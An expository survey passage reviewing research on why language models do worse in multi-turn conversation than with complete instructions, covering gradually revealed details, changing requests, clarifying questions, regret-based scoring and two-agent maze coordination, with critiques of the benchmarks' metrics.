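A reasoning model can work through a problem out of the user's sight and still give a short, friendly answer. Kartáč and colleagues call this the obvious remedy but set it aside as too slow and expensive for a travel assistant.

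Reasoning may delay replies less than feared. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) varied how much two Qwen3 models could reason per turn in simulated medical consultations. Accuracy peaked at an average of about 400 tokens, or roughly four seconds, a pause that would be awkward on the telephone but is tolerable in a text chat. In *VoxMind* (2026), a spoken dialogue system, hidden reasoning makes up only about 12.6% of the tokens the model generates. But strictly limiting reasoning to save time is risky. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a cap of 1,024 tokens reduced Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%.

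Testing whether hidden reasoning closes the gap would require switching it on and off for the same problems, both alone and in dialogue. The closest test is *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which gave reasoning models mathematics problems either alone or after earlier turns of conversation. With earlier turns, one model wrote 5.5% less before its first candidate answer and 21.1% less after it. Other models behaved similarly. The models seem to have cut back mainly on checking their answers, so a conversation can shorten even reasoning that the user never sees. Less checking does not always lead to a wrong answer.

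Hidden reasoning seems to help in some dialogues. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports gains of 7.1 to 14.0 points in five model families. Results are much less consistent when the model has to serve a customer. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five models write private notes before every step while helping simulated customers with shopping, flights and phones. The success rate fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and setting. GPT-5 dropped from 74.8% to 69.6% on shopping, while GPT-4.1 rose from 44% to 52% on flights.

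Anthropic reported better results in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same shopping and flight tasks. With private notes, its score rose from 0.783 to 0.812 on shopping and from 0.370 to 0.570 on flights. But the large gain on flights came with a prompt written for that task, so it can't be attributed to the notes alone. Such notes also differ from the chain of thought a reasoning model learns in training.

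Li and colleagues attribute the losses to models leaving useful information out of their replies. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without notes, GPT-4o warned that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With notes, GPT-4o left out the warning, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

To check whether such omissions caused the failures, the researchers took failed conversations and added the missing information to the reply before the customer's decision. This corrected the model's next action in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the reply wordier, so omissions explain some of the failures but far from all. Instructing GPT-4o to tell customers what they need to know also raised its success rate with notes from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost exactly its rate with neither notes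 nor the instruction. This supports the explanation that models lack interactive skill, a problem BOULDER could hardly detect because its conversations end with the model's answer.

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a simulated user challenges a reasoning model's answer eight times without offering new evidence. In some cases, the model still reaches the right answer in its hidden reasoning but abandons it in its reply. More reasoning would not have helped in these cases, because the model had already solved the problem.

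## Instructions given over several turns

Laban and colleagues have the model write every reply itself, so its own earlier mistakes can mislead it, which could not happen in BOULDER. Several later studies reuse their method. The project's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award from ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

### From one instruction to a conversation

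Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks for each of six tasks: writing a Python function, writing a database query, turning a request into software commands ("actions"), solving a school maths problem, writing a caption for a table, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

A language model cut each instruction into pieces and reworded each piece as something a user might say. The first piece always states the goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. The researchers then tested each instruction ten times whole, ten times as a list of pieces, and ten times as a shuffled list. They dropped an instruction if either list scored below 80% of the whole version, and reviewed the rest by hand. This filter partly explains why models keep 95.1% of their whole-instruction score when they get all the pieces in one message, because it removed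 the instructions that lost the most from rewording. It also makes the comparison with the conversation fairer.

The snowball problem has five pieces: the question, the fight with Jay's sister, and the three facts about his rate, his target and the melting. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and can see all five. After the opening question, it reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. A model that answers "three hours" too early can still correct its answer to five after the user reveals the melting.

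After each reply, GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the model has attempted an answer or done something else, such as asking a question or refusing. If it has attempted an answer, the software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the best answer determines the score.

The main experiment compared three conditions. In the *full* condition the model got the original instruction, in the *concatenated* condition it got the list of pieces in one message, and in the *sharded* condition it got one piece at a time. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Nobody told the models that information would arrive gradually.

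### What the models lost

The average relative drop from the full to the sharded condition was 39%, but it varied a lot by task. The table shows the published scores for each task, averaged over all the models tested on it.

| Task | Solo score | Interactive score | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 50.6 | 21 | 30% |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 35.6 | 52 | 59% |
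| Actions | 90.0 | 50.8 | 39 | 44% |
| School maths | 87.1 | 60.4 | 27 | 31% |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 24.2 | 11 | 32% |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 14.0 | 8 | 36% |

The mean over the six tasks falls from about 66 to 39. The 90% and 65% in the paper's introduction therefore can't be averages over all the tasks, although the drop in points is nearly the same.

The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 lost 35.9% of its solo score and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39.2%. R1's score on database queries fell from 92.1 to 31.5. Both models had up to 10,000 tokens for each reply, ten times the limit for the others, so the token limit probably didn't cause these drops.

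Spreading a task over several turns is not enough to cause a gap. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model did noticeably worse than when it had the whole document. A new sentence rarely changes how the previous ones should be translated, but in the six main tasks, a new piece of the instructions can make the whole earlier answer wrong.

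### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues argue that models in conversation lose reliability much more than ability. They base this on three measures, calculated for each instruction from the scores *S*₁ to *S*₁₀ of its ten runs:

- average performance, *P*, is the mean of the ten scores;
- aptitude, *A*, is their 90th percentile, an estimate of how well the model does in its best runs;
- unreliability, *U*, is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the distance between good runs and bad ones.

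Splitting an instruction across several turns (the sharded condition) instead of giving it all at once (the full condition) lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In the sharded condition, scores for good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

However, these measures give odd results when each run can only pass or fail, as in four of the six tasks. Percentile formulas usually interpolate between neighbouring scores, so with ten runs, the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the worst score to the second worst. If a pass scores 100 and a failure scores 0, one failed run gives a 10th percentile of 90, and two give 0.

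| Passes in ten runs | Average performance | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Over ten attempts at a problem, a second failure raises the unreliability score from 10 to 100, where it stays until only one attempt succeeds. A model that solves the problem only twice gets the same aptitude score as one that always solves it.

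Suppose that conversation cut a model's chance of success on every instruction from 90% to 60%. Its expected aptitude would stay at almost exactly 100, while its unreliability would rise from about 30 to about 96. The measures would show only a loss of reliability, although most people would say the model had become worse at the task.

In conversation, models often succeed on some runs of an instruction and fail on others. If they could not do certain tasks there, they would fail every run of some instructions, and aptitude would fall sharply. The evidence therefore shows that models rarely lose an ability altogether, but it does not show that the ability is undamaged.

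Lowering a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, makes it more consistent, but this helps less in conversation than with complete instructions. With complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 as the temperature went from 1 to 0. In conversation it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

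In a further test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received 31 complicated instructions in one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. Users may therefore run into the problem even if they leave out only one batch of details and add it later.

### How a wrong answer persists

In the maths and programming tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think a premature answer introduces wrong assumptions that the model fails to discard. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the problems that models answer early may also be harder.

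Consistent with their account, each new attempt in a conversation tended to be longer than the one before. Even correct programs written this way were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions, which suggests that the models patched old answers when they should have started again.

Longer replies also went with lower scores. Among conversations by the same model on the same instruction, the fifth with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6. Reasoning models wrote replies 33% longer than other models did, and Laban and colleagues suggest this is one reason their reasoning did not help. The pattern seems different in BOULDER, where many wrong answers came in short replies without any working, but BOULDER conversations end with the model's answer. Here, each reply becomes part of the model's input on the next turn, along with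 any assumptions in it.

If scattered details cause the trouble, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In the *recap* condition, the user ends a failed conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong, listing every piece of the instructions and asking for another attempt. In the *snowball* condition, the user repeats all the earlier pieces each time they add a new one.

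| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap closes about half of the gap. It is a useful test of the cause, though not a realistic remedy, since a user doesn't usually know which message will be the last. Its final message contains everything the model gets in the concatenated condition, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Because no facts are missing, the loss must come from the conversation before the recap, as the context burden explanation predicts.

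When the researchers told GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. If a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the experiment in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because the article describes the 33% drop as relative to the concatenated condition, while the original 39% was relative to the full one. Relative to the concatenated condition, the original drop would have been roughly 36%.

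Not every model follows the trend. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the four pass-or-fail tasks, and its score fell from 91.1 to 48.5, a relative drop of 47%. GPT-4.1 had lost 33% on the same tasks in the original study. The two studies differ in some details, but GPT-4o-mini's interactive score was similar in both, at 50.4 and 53.6, so the set-up alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's result. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning lost 36%, somewhat less than R1's 43% on those tasks. The five even newer models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* all had gaps of more than 13 points.

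### Requests that change

People also change their requests during a conversation, as well as revealing details gradually. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York may change the location to Brooklyn, and then want help booking a table. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues built conversations around such changes. They worked backwards from a problem with a known answer, inventing an earlier related task and wrong details for the user to correct. By the last turn, the user's request is equivalent to the original problem, so the original scoring still applies. Only the final answer is scored, unlike in Laban and colleagues' study.

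The table shows GPT-5.5's scores when each kind of change occurred twice, separately and then all together.

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
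| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 loses only 3 points on maths when the details are revealed gradually. GPT-4.1 lost 21 in the original study, on problems from the same benchmark. This is a hopeful sign, although the newer test spreads the details over only three turns. On web search, GPT-5.5 lost 19 points in the same kind of conversation, strangely more than it lost with all three changes together. Some of that difference is probably chance, since there were only 100 search questions.

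Switching tasks lowered performance most on maths and database queries. After a switch, the model has to drop the old question but keep the details that still apply. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% after two switches.

Reminders also helped in the database conversations with task switches. GPT-5.5 scored 65% without them, 75% when every message restated the current goal and conditions, and 80% when given complete requests. So about two-thirds of the loss seems to come from losing track of the request, and the rest remains even with reminders.

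The length of the conversation mattered much less. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on maths after four turns, and 87.5% when the researchers extended the conversation to seven turns by repeating messages. It scored 82.0% when the seven turns contained more changes. Reasoning made little difference, since the model scored 83.0% with reasoning off and 82.0% with it on.

The results on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, need careful interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, but GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test, and several models, including GPT-5.1, used them all. Fewer than 4 in 100 calls ran or edited code, and the rest looked through files. The zeros therefore reflect the call limit more than how well a model follows a changing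 request. The researchers raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit it more often, so DeepSeek's unchanged score isn't strictly comparable with the other results. There were only 50 problems, so each is worth 2 percentage points.

Programmers usually add to a request over time. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six mostly older models write 542 short programs, then asked for seven further changes to each, such as checking inputs or storing earlier results. They reran the original tests after every turn. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs at some point lost behaviour that had worked before. In a sample of 384 failures, the most common problem was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement, not simple forgetting.

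No model received all eight requirements at once, so this is not an interaction gap in the strict sense. A practical remedy may be to have software check each new version against the earlier tests, go back to the last working version after a failure and let the model try again. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%, but it needs good tests, which many conversations lack.

### The dispute over the cause

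Laban and colleagues blame the models for guessing too soon and then relying too heavily on the guess. Liu and colleagues reply that guessing is a sensible response to training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones.

Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that increasing a model's size cannot make up for details missing from the conversation. The conditional entropy *H*(*I* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains about the user's intent *I* once the conversation *C* is known. They conclude that the system needs another source of information, the user's history *H*ᵤ, which should make *H*(*I* | *C*, *H*ᵤ) much smaller than *H*(*I* | *C*).

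One remedy based on this idea uses a model called the Mediator to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The Mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model, the Refiner, writes these rules by comparing failed conversations with successful attempts at the same instructions given in full. Five instructions per task were enough to produce the rules.

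| Model | Solo score | Interactive score | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's solo average, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Rewriting closes about 60% of the gap for each model, a strong result for a method that needs no training. But it counts against the theory behind the method, because the rules contain little about any particular user. One rule tells the Mediator to collect the numbers and details the user has given and to ignore the assistant's replies. Such a rule could not have recovered necessary details that were missing from the conversation. Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts, and say it fails to work out how the user wants them applied. That is a weakness in how the model reads the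 conversation, and the theory doesn't show that training can't fix it.

Why rewriting works is less clear. Ordinary summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised it to 56.5, so tidying the conversation isn't enough by itself. Discarding the model's earlier answers may help, but in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replacing them with a neutral word added only 2.7 points. Most likely, the model benefits from getting one coherent request without the failed conversation before it.

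Liu and colleagues also suspected that the original study revealed pieces in a confusing random order, although its published version says the simulated user chose pieces to suit the conversation. When they put the pieces in a logical order, GPT-5.2 still lost 43 points, so a confusing order can't be the main cause.

Handa and Azad (2026) separate some of these causes in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a large experiment on retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. They split 750 questions, each requiring several facts, across multiple messages and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Scores fell by an average of 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points when it used only the latest one.

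For some search methods, most of the loss came from rewording the question. BM25, which matches keywords, lost 11.7 points when the question became a list of conversational clues in a single message. It regained 5.2 points when the clues arrived one at a time, because it could search again after each. Methods that first use a language model to pick out the important names and terms lost much less from rewording, and repeating the earlier clues could close the gap completely for these methods.

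But finding the evidence did not guarantee a good answer. Handa and Azad compared cases in which the model found every passage it needed, both when given the complete question and in conversation. Scores were still 11.6 points lower in conversation, so missing evidence can't explain the loss. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model tested, had the highest score in both settings but lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma 4 31B, fifth on complete questions, lost 0.7.

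### How realistic are the simulated users?

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated users. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and found that errors by the simulator or the scoring software disadvantaged the model in less than 2% of them. This shows that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that real users behave the same way.

Laban and colleagues believe that their experiment understates the problem because it gives the model advantages that a real conversation may lack. The user states the goal clearly at the start, supplies every detail by the end, and never misunderstands a reply or gives up in frustration.

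It may also overstate the problem. Real users don't usually give only one small fact per message. More importantly, the simulated user doesn't object to a wrong answer. When the model says three hours, the user just mentions that some snowballs melt. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can mistake this for approval of its answer and treat the new fact as an addition. A person who knew that three hours was wrong would probably say so. But someone who needs help with the problem often doesn't know the answer, and might leave with the wrong one before mentioning the melting.

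## Asking for missing information

In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user still supplied the missing facts after the model guessed too early. Real users may not know that a fact is missing, and then the model has to ask for it. To ask well, the model must decide whether to ask, what to ask about, and when to stop asking and answer.

### What a question is worth

Suppose Ana asks an assistant when to leave for the 6:40 train but doesn't name the station, so the answer is either 6:20 (Central) or 6:05 (Park Street). The assistant gives Central a 60% chance. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and trouble. Answering "6:20" at once is worth 0.6 on average. Asking which station she means ensures a right answer, so it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.3 more than answering at once.

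In general, the net value of a question is

*V* = *p*(after) − *p*(now) − *c*,

where *p*(now) is the chance that the model's best guess is right, *p*(after) is the average chance once it has heard the reply, and *c* is the cost of asking.

If 95% of travellers used Central, the same question would raise the expected score by only 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should just answer. Asking whether the user has a ticket carries the same penalty and doesn't help to identify the station. Once the user has named the station, any further question only lowers the score. If a wrong answer did real harm and counted as −4, answering at 95% confidence would have an expected score of only 0.75, and asking would be better again.

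### Noticing that something is missing

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths problems that lacked information needed to solve them. Some were bare formulas, such as "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?" Another 582 were school maths problems from which the researchers removed one necessary number. A model succeeded if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table shows results for the school problems.

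| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The last three are reasoning models. They wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and all but o1 pointed out the missing number less often than the ordinary models did.

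The models' reasoning usually included signs that information might be missing. In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought raised the possibility that the question was unsolvable, on average by its second step. But it then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. This habit also spreads easily through training. After Fan and colleagues trained a small non-reasoning model on just 50 of R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it wrote more and pointed out gaps less often.

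More recent reasoning models still have this problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on questions from several fields, including history and medical diagnosis. Qwen3-30B-Thinking identified that information was missing in 52.9% of the incomplete questions but declined to answer only 21.1% of them. When the researchers told it to check first that it had everything it needed, it declined to answer 65.8%. The model could evidently do this check but didn't unprompted, which fits the unused reasoning explanation. The instruction also lowered the share of complete questions it answered correctly from 97.5% to 94.0%.

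*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on 274 incomplete problems and also grades how they handle the missing information. A silent guess scores 0, a guess with a stated assumption 25, a refusal 50, a formula containing the unknown quantity 75, and a question 100. GPT-5 averaged 20.1, the highest of the models listed. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2, so it must have guessed silently on at least three-quarters of the problems.

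It is less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. Qwen3-235B scored 12.3 when it answered directly and 6.8 when it reasoned first, but Qwen-Plus scored higher when it reasoned first (7.5, compared with 6.7). Tong and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers to problems that had no missing information. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7, but the researchers had previously trained it to handle missing facts, so the new training may simply have undone the earlier training. Llama 3.1 8B had not had that earlier training, and its score rose from 3.3 to 6.2.

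### Choosing the question

A model that notices a gap still has to work out which fact would fill it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, compared this skill with ordinary problem solving on the same material. Each incomplete problem lacks exactly one fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many she has now. As an equation, this is

*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1.

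The right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start, *x*₀. Asking how many she ate is useless because the problem already includes that number.

The best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time on school maths, but did much worse on logic and planning problems. In the logic problems, the model gets rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and must find the one further fact that would settle whether Alice has some other property. In the planning problems, it has to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. The table gives results for models told to reason step by step. Its last column covers only problems for which the model could solve at least one complete version.

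| Model and task | Solved complete version | Chose right question | Chose right question, solvable problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, logic | 88.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, logic | 78.6% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, planning | 53.5% | 46.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planning | 69.5% | 34.0% | 43.4% |

These results suggest that a model can be able to solve a problem but unable to identify what information to ask for. The logic results exaggerate this difference, however, because the problems have yes-or-no answers. A model can get half of them right by guessing, whereas it must pick the right question from about 38 on average. For the same reason, excluding the problems a model couldn't solve removed very few. Gemma 2 2B solved the complete versions at the rate of chance, yet 1,101 of its 1,150 problems stayed in.

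The planning comparison is better, because guessing hardly ever produces a working plan, but it isn't quite fair either. On complete problems, the model was asked for a plan that reaches the goal. When a problem was missing information, the model had to choose the question whose answer determines which plan is shortest, but the published instructions for choosing a question never mention the shortest plan. The model may therefore have made some of its wrong choices because it misunderstood the task.

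Deciding whether to ask and what to ask also seem to be fairly separate skills. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and let models reply "not sure". That was the right reply to 41.8% of the planning problems, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave it to fewer than 5%. Across models and problems, success at spotting a gap correlated only weakly with success at choosing the question (0.09 to 0.29).

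### Asking again, or stopping

A real user may answer a clarifying question vaguely or not at all, and then the model has to decide whether to ask again. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this decision. They wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", and continued each with six kinds of simulated user, for a total of 6,120 dialogues. One user replies precisely, one refuses to say more, and the other four are vague, off topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. The model should always ask a question on the first turn. On the second, it should answer the precise user and the one who refuses, and ask the others again.

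Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too early and get worse as the dialogue goes on. The first-turn results support the first claim, since the models answered without asking in 11% to 47% of cases.

The second claim is doubtful. GPT-4.1's reported accuracy falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second, and o3's falls from 71.8% to 46.1%. But the paper also breaks down second-turn accuracy by type of user, and those results average 72.1% for GPT-4.1 and 64.2% for o3. For all ten models, multiplying this average by first-turn accuracy gives the reported second-turn figure to within one point. So the reported figure apparently counts a second decision as correct only if the first was correct too. By the averages alone, some models decline from the first turn to the second and others improve, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which rises from 53.4% to 71.2%.

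The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 did worse on the second turn than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which each averaged 72.1%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.6%.

Many of the second-turn errors were unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded with another question to 63% of the precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 85% of the replies in which the user declined to say more.

### Regret

Counting right and wrong decisions doesn't show how much each error matters. In July 2026, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which scores the whole dialogue. The model gets a question with several possible meanings, such as who the main actors are in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. It can ask a simulated user up to five questions before it answers. Its reward is

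*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*,

where *U* is 1 if it settles on the meaning the user had in mind and 0 otherwise, *C* is a charge for every token it writes, and *P* is the sum of penalties for things like irrelevant or redundant questions.

*Regret* is the reward of a reference strategy minus the model's reward. The reference strategy is a planning program that knows the possible meanings and which questions would tell them apart. Since asking matters more in some dialogues than in others, Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the most that asking could gain:

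normalised regret = (*R*(reference) − *R*(model)) / (*R*(reference) − *R*(immediate answer)).

In the train example, the reference strategy asks one question and earns 0.9, while an immediate answer earns 0.6. A model that asks two questions earns 0.8, so its regret is 0.1 and its normalised regret is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the reference strategy, and a value above 1 means it did worse than answering at once.

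The table shows some of the results with a cooperative user.

| Model | Reasoning | Found the right meaning | Questions per dialogue | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | on | 79.6% | 1.15 | 0.70 |
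| Grok 4.1 Fast | off | 79.9% | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | on | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | off | 63.9% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| K2Think V2 | on | 74.5% | 4.08 | 8.75 |

The cleanest comparison comes from the three models tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped Qwen considerably and Grok slightly, but made DeepSeek slightly worse. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that doesn't reason before answering, came very close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested. Evidently a model doesn't need strong solo reasoning to ask well, at least when one short question is usually enough. But even Gemini got less than half of the possible benefit from asking.

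K2Think V2 lost a lot through poor strategy. It asked too many questions, three times as many as Gemini, but most of its loss came from writing at enormous length, which made its token charge 33 times as high as Gemini's.

Less helpful users made asking less efficient. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.33 questions per dialogue instead of 1.07, but found the right meaning less often (67.1% of cases).

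### When not to ask

Asking is not always worthwhile, even when a request is ambiguous. Ta and colleagues also tested three models on product searches, where a request might fit several items. Normalised regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Qwen and Grok would therefore have done better to recommend something immediately, and Llama would have done about as well.

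Ambiguous questions also often have an obvious default meaning. Someone who asks what Neymar is known for almost certainly means the footballer. Ta and colleagues removed such questions from RegretBench because asking for clarification would be unnatural. That makes the benchmark fairer to models that ask, but the results can't show whether a model avoids unnecessary questions.

ClarifyMT-Bench is stricter. It classes "Tell me about quantum computing" as ambiguous and gives no credit to a model that answers without first asking for clarification. DeepSeek-V3 asked for clarification on only 16.5% of requests with unclear scope, like this one. Most people would probably prefer a short overview to a question about how much they want to know, since they can always ask for more.

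A model can also answer for each possibility instead of asking. "Leave by 6:20 from Central or 6:05 from Park Street" is right whichever station the user has in mind and saves them a turn. This works when there are only a few possibilities and each is quick to answer. If there are many, the model can state an assumption and let the user correct it.

Tong and colleagues give little credit for answering with a stated assumption. One of their problems defines [*n*] as the sum of the factors of *n* for any positive whole number below 10, then asks for 11, which is strictly impossible because 11 is outside that range. A helpful reply might be "28, assuming the definition also holds above 10". It would apparently score 25, half as much as a refusal, although it tells the user what is uncertain and is probably what they wanted. The ranking makes more sense in medicine, where a user might act on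 the answer and overlook the assumption.

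## Two copies of a model with half the information each

In most studies on missing information, the user holds the facts and the model only has to ask for them. In the maze test by Davidson and colleagues, two models each hold half of the information, so each must also decide what to tell the other, and both must describe things in the same way.

### Half a map each

Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid with walls in about 30% of its cells and a shortest route of roughly 7 to 9 steps. Each agent gets a text map in which question marks hide about half the cells, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can talk for up to 50 turns. They have to agree on every step before taking it, so neither can finish the maze alone.

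Nobody tells the agents how to refer to places or moves, so they can misunderstand each other. In the exchange between two copies of Grok 3, copy A can see that the cell in row 1, column 2 is open, and calls it (1,2). Copy B takes the first number to be the column, so it looks at row 2, column 1, where its own map shows a wall. Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) doesn't expose the mismatch, because those coordinates are the same in either order. Copy A also makes an ordinary mistake and reports (2,1) as open, although its map hides that cell. Both copies can read a map, but they haven't done the grounding, which here would have taken one sentence about which number comes first.

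Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract the agreed route from each conversation. Software then read the route under many possible coordinate systems and kept the most favourable result. The main score is the *weighted outcome*,

*W* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position the agents reached. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents walk into a wall when they are 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A solved maze scores 1. Agents that end up 10 steps away score −0.25.

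Partial credit makes weak pairs look better than they are. The table shows results for two copies of the same model.

| Model | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |
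| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini got 39% of the way to the goal on average but almost never reached it, although the model can solve such mazes alone.

About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the full map, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Conversation length probably doesn't explain the drop, since most conversations ended within 20 to 40 messages, typically of under 100 tokens each, and few failures came from running out of turns. The prompt may have hurt the pairs by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. The solo prompt had the same line, but a model working alone doesn't have to spend time agreeing on notation.

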